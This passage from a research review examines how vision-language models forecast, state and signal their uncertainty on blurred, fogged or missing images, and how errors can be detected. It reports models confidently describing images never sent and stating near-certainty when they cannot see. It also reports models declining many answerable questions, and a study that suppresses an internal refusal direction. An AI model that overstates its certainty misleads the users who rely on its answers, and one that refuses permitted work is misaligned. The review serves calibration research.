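| Occlusion | 25 | 23 | 18 | 25 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 9 | 24 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 17 | 26 |
| More objects to count | 27 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

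Nearly all the VLMs predicted that blur and occlusion would lower their accuracy, and most overestimated the drop. Many predicted 0% accuracy on the worst images, but on multiple-choice questions their accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. The score makes some of this pessimism look worse than it is, because a model that predicts 0% for unreadable images has judged the images correctly and only failed to allow for lucky guesses.

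In the counting results, every open model made the opposite error and predicted too small a fall. Of the 27 models, 22 gave nearly the same forecast for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. The forecasts may depend more on how damaged a picture looks than on how hard the question has become. If so, they would be least useful for a photograph that looks acceptable but has lost the one detail that matters, such as a digit on a label.

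The proprietary models did better than the open ones. On blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the other models' average fall in accuracy, compared with 15 points for the open models. On lower resolution, that average was off by 13.5 and 12.1 points for these two models, because their accuracy started about 20 points above that of the open models and fell to the same level. Their own forecasts were only slightly closer, off by about 13 and 11 points.

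The average is a demanding comparison because it comes from running many other models on labelled questions, while the model making the forecast sees only three examples. A model that loses to it may still have some information about its own limits. But a developer who wants to know how far blur will reduce a model's accuracy should look at other models' test results before asking the model itself. Kim and Moon tested this on a practical decision, choosing the smallest or most compressed image that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 levels from the best one when based on their own forecasts, and 0.8 levels away when based on the other models' results. Training three of the models on their own past results reduced their distance from the best choice from 1.7 levels to 1.0, but using the other models' results reduced it to 0.7.

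Kim and Moon then looked for information about what is hard for one model in particular. Let $R_a$ be the other models' average accuracy on a kind of task $a$, $y_a$ the model's own accuracy, and $s_a$ a signal from the model, such as its forecast or its average answer probability. They fit two straight lines,

$$y_a=\alpha+\beta R_a+e_a,\qquad s_a=\alpha'+\beta' R_a+d_a$$

and correlate the leftovers $e_a$ and $d_a$. The leftover $e_a$ is positive where the model does better than the others' results suggest. A signal that merely follows what is hard for every model scores zero. The open model GLM-4.6V-Flash, for instance, scored 76% on finding small objects, where the others averaged 66%, and 52% on visual mathematics, where they averaged 57%. It forecast 82% for both.

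Across 26 open models, forecasts scored an average of 0.12 on this measure. Answer probability scored 0.26, even though Kim and Moon measured it on only five questions of each kind and did not tell the models whether their answers were right. Confidence stated straight after answering scored 0.13, barely higher than the forecasts. The gap between answer probability and forecasts was wider for the two proprietary models that expose their probabilities. When measured on all the questions, answer probability scored 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while their forecasts scored −0.03 and −0.45.

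There is less evidence for degraded images, because Kim and Moon tested answer probability only on lower resolution. Among the 16 models that receive fewer image tokens when the picture is smaller, answer probability had a correlation of 0.23 with the part of the fall specific to each model, compared with 0.13 for the forecasts. The 95% interval for the forecasts runs from −0.07 to 0.32, which includes 0.23. Answer probability therefore carries some information about a model's own losses, but the experiment does not establish how much better it is than asking the model.

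### Permission to decline

Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, report much better results from adding a single instruction. In the first version of the work, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), they asked six models (Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 2 7B, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini) to sort 1,000 corrupted photographs into ten everyday categories such as cat, ship and truck. Without the added instruction, accuracy fell sharply as Gaussian noise increased. Different models labelled one very noisy photograph of a cat as a dog, a person or a car. Wang and Nalisnick then told the models to reply "unknown" if they found an image very ambiguous, and all six did so for the cat. Over the full set of photographs, the models rejected more images as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much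 higher, nearly perfect in several settings.

Accuracy on the answered images overstates performance because it doesn't penalise a model for rejecting images it could have classified. Rejection also depended partly on the prompt. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 rejected few images when they had to give only a label, but began to reject ambiguous ones when they wrote a caption first. The newer models rejected noisy images with or without a caption.

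A second experiment shows that a model allowed to decline may also reject valid images. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity, with 500 drawings of random lines. They told the models to label each ECG normal or abnormal and to reply "unknown" to anything else. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 drawings, but only 36% of its rejections were drawings, so it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. The instruction allowed "unknown" for a trace that fitted neither label, so some of these rejections may have fairly reflected the limits of the model's diagnostic skill. On everyday photographs, where the models had to reject objects outside ten given categories, at least 96% of each model's rejections were correct.

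Wang and Nalisnick tested models on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape, and used disagreement among the volunteers as a measure of ambiguity. The models' accuracy fell as disagreement rose, and allowing them to answer "unknown" improved it only marginally. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lack the specialist knowledge to recognise an ambiguous galaxy. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different kinds of images. Noise visibly damages a photograph of a cat, whereas an ambiguous galaxy can be a clean image of an object between two categories. Adding the same noise to clear galaxy images would help to separate the two explanations.

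A refusal is all or nothing, so Wang and Nalisnick also devised a graded signal, caption diversity. They have the model describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A separate language model converts each caption into a vector, so that captions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of captions:

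$$D=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for caption $i$ and $n$ is 20, which gives 190 pairs. $D$ is close to zero if every caption describes a cat on a sofa, and much higher if the captions variously describe a cat, a rug and a snowy field. In the tests, diversity rose with corruption, and images that a model rejected had more diverse captions than those it classified. A developer can therefore estimate, without labelled images, whether a model is likely to decline difficult images. For the galaxies, diversity stayed flat as the volunteers' disagreement rose, which correctly predicted that the "unknown" option would have little effect. However, a model that repeats the same wrong description 20 times gets the same score as one that is consistently right.

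Larger and more recent models also have trouble declining the right questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on computer-generated indoor scenes in which furniture stood between the camera and an object. The furniture hides information without reducing image quality. Every question offered "Cannot determine" as an option, which was correct for 22% of them, mostly questions about the position or size of an object that was almost completely hidden.

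Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. No model exceeded 55% on both. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, with a precision of 62% and a recall of 51%. Out of every 100 questions, 22 had no answer. GPT-4o abstained on about 33 questions, of which 14 were unanswerable. GPT-5-mini abstained on only three and answered 20 of the 22 unanswerable ones. Yet the models did well when Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether the object was visible, so they seem to have difficulty using that information when the question is about something else.

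A stronger prompt mainly made the models more cautious overall. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to check the visible evidence step by step before choosing, its recall rose from 8% to 30%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 55%. With 22% of questions unanswerable, the share of correct responses falls from about 53% to 49%. The change could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does far more harm than a refusal.

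The models were also poor at recognising when they needed another picture. In a separate set of scenes, the camera angle made two equally large objects look different in size or made the smaller of two objects look larger. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the most informative of five views, it was right 71% of the time. When it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then choose a better one, it succeeded only 29% of the time, no better than chance.

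### Why the three tests disagree

Suppose a model can answer questions about 40 out of 100 blurred photographs correctly. A perfect forecast of its accuracy would be 40%, but that doesn't identify which 40 it will get right. To be useful for that, its confidence in each answer has to be higher on those 40 than on the other 60. To decline well, the model must also use this difference to decide when to answer, with a cutoff that depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a model could forecast a steep fall in accuracy under blur and then report 90% confidence for every blurred photograph.

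In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) measured confidence percentages and refusals on the same images. They added simulated fog to photographs, drew a red box around one object and asked five small open models to identify it from four options. They graded the fog by visibility, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. These distances are approximate because they depend on a computer's estimate of depth in each photograph. One model, SmolVLM2, never gave a readable percentage and chose "I cannot tell" on 96% of the clear images. The table compares the other four models' results on clear images and in fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres.

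| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% → 38% | 95% → 90% | 1% → 85% | 0% → 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% → 31% | 90% → 92% | 2% → 97% | 0% → 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% → 36% | 100% → 99% | 4% → 92% | 3% → 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% → 41% | 95% → 72% | 3% → 95% | 1% → 88% |

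Three of these models respond strongly to fog in their refusals but not in their percentages. The wording of the refusal option also matters, since Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I don't know" much less often than the option that named the unclear image. The percentages stayed high even when Fauzan and Surya told two of the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 96% and InternVL3.5-2B averaged 90%. Ferdous reports a similar gap between the confidence two small models state and their answer probabilities.

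Steady confidence is a problem only if accuracy has fallen. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five fog levels of ImageNet-C correspond to typical visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At those levels, all five models stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on clear images, so a test that used only that fog would have made their steady confidence percentages look reasonable.

The refusals nearly disappeared when Fauzan and Surya instead asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a dog, and offered "Yes", "No" and the same "I cannot tell" option. At 7.8 metres, the four models in the table chose "I cannot tell" at most 10% of the time. In the thickest fog they almost never chose it, and without the option they answered "No" to nearly everything. Three of them stated an average confidence of 99% or more, while InternVL3.5-2B's average fell to 40%. A user who asks whether the thing ahead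 is a person would get a confident "No" about a picture that shows almost nothing but fog.

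## Why do models stay confident when they cannot see?

When a model answers a question about a picture of fog with a confident "No", most of the causes that researchers have proposed explain only why it answers at all, not why it says it is almost certain.

The evidence for these explanations varies in kind. In an intervention, researchers change one thing, such as the picture or the training reward, and see what happens to the answer. A correlation shows only that two things occur together, such as a certain pattern inside the network and a certain kind of reply.

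### Answering from the question and the scene

The simplest intervention is to remove the image, which Lan and colleagues tried with 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. About half of the photographs contain the object. The researchers replaced each photograph with a black image, or mixed it with 75% random noise, and let the models answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". In the table, "present" and "absent" refer to the original photograph.

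| Model | Black image: "yes" (present / absent) | Noise: "unknown" | Noise: "yes" among the other answers (present / absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% / 0% | 0% | 53% / 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% / 0% | 3% | 34% / 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% / 0% | 0% | 46% / 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% / 0% | 81% | 68% / 4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% / 0% | 1% | 61% / 16% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% / 0% | 16% | 75% / 9% |
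| Gemma-3-12B | 36% / 36% | 78% | 100% / 100% |

Shown a black image, six of the seven models answered "no" almost every time, though one of the six, InternVL3-8B, chose "unknown" for 11% of the questions. The seventh, Gemma-3-12B, answered "yes" to about a third of the questions, whether or not the object had been in the original image. Under noise, Gemma-3-12B answered "yes" whenever it did not answer "unknown", while the other six still answered "yes" far more often when the object was present, so they were using what remained of the picture.

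When the image is black, the answer "no" is literally true and earns half marks on this benchmark, but a user may take it as an all-clear.

Lan and colleagues also blacked out only the pixels of the object in question. The models had answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the photographs that contained the object, and afterwards they still did for 67% to 94%. The black shape keeps the object's outline, which may reveal what it was, so the researchers then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. If the rest of the scene suggests baseball, a model may report a glove that is no longer there.

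The answer probabilities changed more than the answers did. For photographs that contained the object, the average probability of "yes" was 0.93 with the original image, 0.77 with the object blacked out, 0.60 with the object replaced and 0.47 with a black image. The language prior and the surrounding scene can explain why a model still gives an answer, but not why it would report certainty when its probabilities had moved towards 0.5.

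Models can also assign high probability to answers that barely depend on the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines the 20% of each model's answers that were least sensitive to the image. For most models, 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong and had a probability above the model's median on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers based on language alone. On POPE, the share was 5% to 15%. This is a weak correlation, because if half the answers in such a group were wrong and probability were unrelated to correctness, about a quarter would be both wrong and above the median by chance.

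### Describing pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested models with no image. It gave 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, which the paper calls a mirage. When asked for a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was from Texas. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon.

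The rate of mirages depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Given a prompt with an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing picture more often, but a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage. The models seem to infer from the text that a picture exists, even when none arrived. If an upload fails, the user may therefore get a description instead of an error message.

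Answers given without the image are often right. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Part of this accuracy comes from ordinary guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them, so the text added about 24 points over guessing and the images added about 18 more.

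GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was not told. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that models have two modes, a cautious one for guessing and another in which they behave as if the picture were there. But the model was also told to write out its reason, and that alone may have changed how it answered.

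*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers asked each question in several wordings, with and without its image. When the image was missing, slightly rewording some questions changed whether the model declined or answered anyway. The researchers labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise such replies from the model's internal activity while the image was present. On matched pairs of replies, the best probes were right 96% to 97% of the time for radiology questions and 71% to 91% for two sets of exam questions.

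Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. A model may answer directly from the question's wording, or it may form an internal substitute for the picture and answer from that. If they are right, removing guessable questions from the training data would help only with the first. But the evidence is correlational, and the label is rough because it doesn't distinguish a model that ignored the picture from one that read an easy picture correctly but could also have guessed the answer.

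### Where the damage acts inside the network

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly with a clean image and wrongly with a degraded one. While the model processed the degraded image, they replaced the values of some image tokens with those from the clean image. If the model then answered correctly, restoring those tokens was enough to reverse the error.

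To decide which tokens to restore first, the researchers gave each token *i* a score:

$$r_i=\bigl\langle h_i^{c}-h_i^{d},\;\nabla_{h_i^{d}}\log p(a_c\mid x_d,q)\bigr\rangle$$

Here $h_i^c$ and $h_i^d$ are the token's vectors for the clean and the degraded image, $x_d$ is the degraded image, $q$ is the question, and $a_c$ is the answer the model gave to the clean image. The second term is the direction in which a small change to the token's vector would most increase the probability of $a_c$. A token scores high if restoring its clean vector would push the model strongly towards $a_c$.

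The ranking test covered five of the study's seven models. Four of the five have a vision encoder: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In these four, restoring the 12 to 23 highest-scoring tokens in the encoder brought back half as many right answers as restoring every token. Reaching the same level by restoring tokens in random order took 89 to 200 tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens in total.

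The damage that matters most can therefore be confined to a small part of the model's representation of the image. This may be one reason why a general impression of image quality is a poor guide. For example, a photograph of a tablet box can be mostly clear even though the few tokens that encode the dose are ruined.

Image tokens also have to be restored early. In the first language-model layer that Bhutani and colleagues tested, restoring all of them recovered 92% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model. In the last layer tested, restoring them recovered at most 2%, while restoring the tokens of the question and answer options recovered nearly all. By that depth, the information behind the answer has moved from the image tokens to the text tokens. Probes could still read information from the image tokens at depths where restoring them no longer worked, so information that a probe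 can read does not necessarily drive the answer. The same caution applies to the probes of Ben-Levi and colleagues.

This intervention shows that damage to particular image tokens can cause wrong answers. It doesn't show why the model is confident in them, because the researchers recorded only the chosen option. They also excluded questions that the model could answer from its language prior alone. Recording the answer probability and stated confidence as each token is restored would show whether confidence changes with the evidence or stays high throughout.

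### When the text offers another answer

Users often send text along with a picture, such as a report with a chart. If the picture is hard to read, a sensible reader would rely more on the text. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested whether VLMs do this by giving them an image and a text that supported different answers, then making one progressively harder to read.

In one test, the image showed one arithmetic problem and the text contained another. In a second, a chart and a written report gave different figures in answer to the same question. The researchers blurred the image and added noise, or deleted and replaced characters in the text. They measured a model's preference by comparing the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, of the two answers:

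$$m=\ell(a_T)-\ell(a_I),\qquad \ell(a)=\frac{\log p(a\mid c)}{|a|}$$

where $a_T$ is the answer supported by the text, $a_I$ the answer supported by the image, $c$ the whole prompt and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. A rise in $m$ means a shift towards the text.

All six open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, shifted towards the text as the image got worse, but by very different amounts. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the median shift was 0.06 on one set of arithmetic problems and 2.96 on the charts. This means that, per token, the probability of the text's answer relative to the image's answer rose by about 7% on the arithmetic problems and to 19 times its earlier value on the charts. Five of the six models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged image on the arithmetic problems, but all six reacted more strongly to a damaged image on the charts. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini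 3.5 Flash, judged by their answers alone, also reacted more strongly to a damaged image on the charts. The pattern persisted when plain tables replaced the charts, and after an adjustment for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy.

VLMs therefore have no fixed rule for discounting a poor image. In the arithmetic test, several models followed the text over the image even when the image was clean, which may partly explain why blurring it changed so little. These experiments are also interventions, but they forced the models to choose between two answers and did not measure doubt. High confidence can be justified when a model relies on clear text instead of an unreadable image, provided the user knows which source the answer came from. The woman with the tablet box sends only a photograph and a question, so the model has no second source, only its prior about common doses.

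### What training rewards

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that standard training leaves a model free to ignore the picture. Training lowers a loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest loss that any model can reach, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ the lowest for a model that never uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that

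$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}^{*}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If half of all tablet boxes in the training data say 200 mg and half say 100 mg, a legible photograph is worth one bit. If 90% say 200 mg, it is worth 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from looking.

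A model that had learned only this prior would not necessarily be overconfident. Given a black image, it would assign 200 mg a probability of 0.9, and it would be right nine times in ten on boxes like those in its training data. It becomes overconfident when the boxes in use differ from those in its training data.

Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't determine how a model should respond to them. They tested both this explanation and the weak incentive to use the image. Training that favoured the correct image over incorrect ones, using the contrast from their theory, left the rate of mirages almost unchanged. Training on blank and mismatched images with refusal as the right answer, together with a related contrast, cut the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, but also led to some refusals on valid images. The lack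 of such examples therefore seems to matter more than the weak incentive.

Grading may add to the problem, because most language-model tests reward guessing over abstaining, as do the multiple-choice benchmarks for degraded images. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice when only right answers earn a point. It also finds that only one of the influential language-model evaluations it reviews, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), even WildBench's scoring guide suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

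A benchmark can shape a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between versions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct route through GRPO, a training method that compares several replies to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. For example, a model might give eight replies when asked for the dose on an unreadable tablet box: two lucky guesses, five wrong ones and one "I cannot tell". Only the lucky guesses earn a point, so the average reward is 0.25. Relative to that average, each lucky guess scores +0.75 and every other reply scores −0.25, so training discourages "I cannot tell" as much as a wrong dose.

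If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns none, and "I don't know" earns *r* points, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Because the experiment changed the reward directly, it shows that rewards can change how often a model guesses. But the models handled only text, and the experiment does not establish whether rewards are why today's VLMs guess about dark photographs.

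Instructions can also change how often a model declines to answer questions about the same image. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, added an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had answered every question before, then declined between 28% and 56% of them, depending on the benchmark. LLaVA-1.6-7B declined only 3% to 13%. Many of the declined questions had answers that were clearly visible in the image.

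Gupta and Chakraborty then located a direction in the models' internal activity that separates refusals from answers. Suppressing it restored answers based on the image, without changing the image or training the models further. This suggests that a partly separate process controls whether a model declines, so a model could register a poor image and still answer. But they only turned refusals into answers, and did not test whether strengthening the same direction would make a model decline to answer on the blurred photographs where it should.

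### Is the stated number a habit of speech?

Grading rewards models for answering but usually ignores their stated confidence, so it can't fully explain why a model gives 90% as its confidence. The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and may simply have learned that numbers like 90% usually follow a request for confidence. In Ferdous's tests, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even though its answer probabilities in the same replies separated right answers from wrong ones quite well.

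*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tests this idea by intervention. The model first describes what it sees and reasons about it, then gives its confidence scores. The experiment varies the description or the reasoning and measures how much the scores change, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When the description changed, the divergence for Qwen3-VL-8B stayed at or below 0.1 in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. For a version of the model trained to be better calibrated, the share was 70% to 79%. Some of this stability would be reasonable if the different descriptions were equally reliable, but scores that depended closely on the description should have changed more often.

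Some models become more confident when the image is removed, so habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma-4B's average stated confidence in its chosen answer was 57 out of 100 with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or none. InternVL3-8B's rose from 18.5 to 57.6. A real scan may partly support several diagnostic categories, dividing the model's confidence among them. A blank image supports none, so nothing would draw confidence away from the model's default answer.

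## Can errors be detected from signals the model does not state?

Errors can often be detected from signals the model does not state, at least when the damage to the image is moderate. A model that writes "90%" after every answer still produces other signals, such as the probabilities of its tokens and how much its answers vary when it replies several times. Software can turn these into a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and a developer who pays to use a proprietary model may see only its answers.

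| Method | What the software measures | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average probability of the answer's tokens | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Repeated answers | Variation in meaning when the model answers again | About ten more answers | Answers only |
| Image perturbation | Variation in meaning across slightly altered copies of the image | About ten more answers | Answers only |
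| Probe | Prediction of a small classifier that reads vectors inside the network | Almost none, after training | The network's internal activity |
| Combined methods | One score from several signals | The sum of the parts | Usually the network's internal activity |

### Answer probability

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous) compared answer probability with stated confidence on the same answers. It tested two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. For each of 100 food photographs, the models had to choose the name of the dish from four options. A program also imitated six faults of phone pictures (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and lost resolution), each at three severity levels. With the clean photographs, that makes 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

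Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed close to 0.9 throughout. Its answer probability was much more informative, with an error-detection AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions where the model made errors. However, six of those 17 conditions had only one error each, so their AUROCs are weak evidence. The table shows the conditions with at least five errors, with 95% intervals in brackets.

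| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, middle level | 7 | 0.64 (0.49–0.83) | 0.85 (0.72–0.96) |
| Glare, highest level | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| JPEG compression, highest level | 5 | 0.88 (0.50–1.00) | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) |
| Motion blur, highest level | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Lost resolution, middle level | 5 | 0.60 (0.50–0.84) | 0.97 (0.94–1.00) |
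| Lost resolution, highest level | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Low light, middle level | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Low light, highest level | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

In four of these rows (motion blur, both levels of lost resolution and the middle level of low light), the two intervals do not overlap. These rows are better evidence than the four conditions that Ferdous singles out as statistically robust, because each of those conditions has only one wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, so when only one answer is wrong, they cannot show how a second wrong answer would have ranked.

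The last row is the exception. At the most severe darkness level, where the program cut brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B did no better than random guessing. No signal can reliably rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones, so a low AUROC is expected. The real failure is that the model's average confidence barely fell on the dark photographs. Its stated confidence fell by 0.03 and its answer probability by 0.06, while accuracy fell by 77 points. Similarly, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its average answer probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.84.

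SmolVLM's answer probability was also generally a weaker signal. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and nine of its 19 intervals extended to 0.5 or below. This signal can't be compared with the model's stated confidence, because SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of 15 trial attempts.

Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all confidence values by the same rule and so cannot make nearly constant values vary with the lighting. The version fitted to clean images raised 0.90 to about 0.99. This reduced ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it in the most severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756.

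The study has one author and used one set of photographs, all degraded by a program. The prompt for Qwen2-VL-2B included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which Ferdous acknowledges may partly explain why the stated confidence hardly varied. The collapse in the dark may also depend on the procedure. In the follow-up study, where the same model reached 60%, Ferdous used a different prompt and gave credit for correct replies that ignored the requested format. In that study, the answer probability of the larger Qwen2-VL-7B had an AUROC of at least 0.89 in every condition, including the dark ones. The advantage of answer probability over stated confidence is also consistent with Kim and Moon's results.

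Results for other models are less encouraging. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) tests SmolVLM2-500M and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4 bits per parameter, both small enough to run on cheap hardware. On 2,000 open questions about ordinary photographs, the Qwen model's answer probability averaged 0.999 and never fell below 0.9, yet only 55.6% of its answers were right. The paper concludes that this probability is useless for deciding which answers to accept, but its evidence doesn't establish that, because it reports calibration figures and no AUROC. If right answers tended to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, the probability would still rank answers usefully, although a threshold that fine would be fragile.

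The paper's blur test used 100 images that both models had answered correctly. After moderate Gaussian blur, each still got 97 right. The uncompressed Qwen model had originally answered 97 correctly and still got all of those right. Differences of three images are too small to rank the models, and choosing images that both had answered correctly probably favoured easy ones. The test also doesn't show whether confidence falls with blur, since it measured confidence only on the unblurred images.

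### Agreement among repeated answers

A method from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separates doubt about the answer from doubt about its wording. The model answers the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups:

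$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input and *P*(*c*|*x*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. If a provider hides the token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace them. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

Suppose an app asks a model ten times what dose a photographed box of tablets contains:

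| Reply | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "200 mg" | 4 | 200 mg |
| "Each tablet contains 200 mg" | 2 | 200 mg |
| "0.2 g" | 1 | 200 mg |
| "100 mg" | 2 | 100 mg |
| "250 mg" | 1 | 250 mg |

The three meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the semantic entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits. Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give 2.12 bits and overstate the doubt. The entropy would be zero if all ten replies meant 200 mg, and 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings.

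Across 30 combinations of text-only models and question sets, semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings. The software that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. In one case it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, so semantic entropy indicated uncertainty although the answers agreed.

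A more serious limit, shared by Wang and Nalisnick's caption diversity, is that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say so themselves, and they designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A poor photograph can cause systematic errors because the vision encoder converts it into the same vectors each time, and chance enters only when the language model picks words. If blur makes the encoder represent a 1 as a clear 2, all ten answers start from that 2. They will probably agree on 200 mg, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

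### Disturbing the image instead of the words

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Visual Semantic Entropy* using VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. They used only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly, so a good method should report high uncertainty for all of them. To estimate how definite the model's reading of each picture was, they converted each image token's vector into probabilities over the vocabulary and measured how concentrated these were. Semantic entropy was high where the reading was vague but low where it was definite, even though those answers were also wrong.

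Their remedy is to vary the image. The model first answers normally. The software then makes ten copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and has the model answer the same question once per copy. It groups the answers by meaning, chooses the most typical answer $p_k$ in each group, and computes

$$U=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

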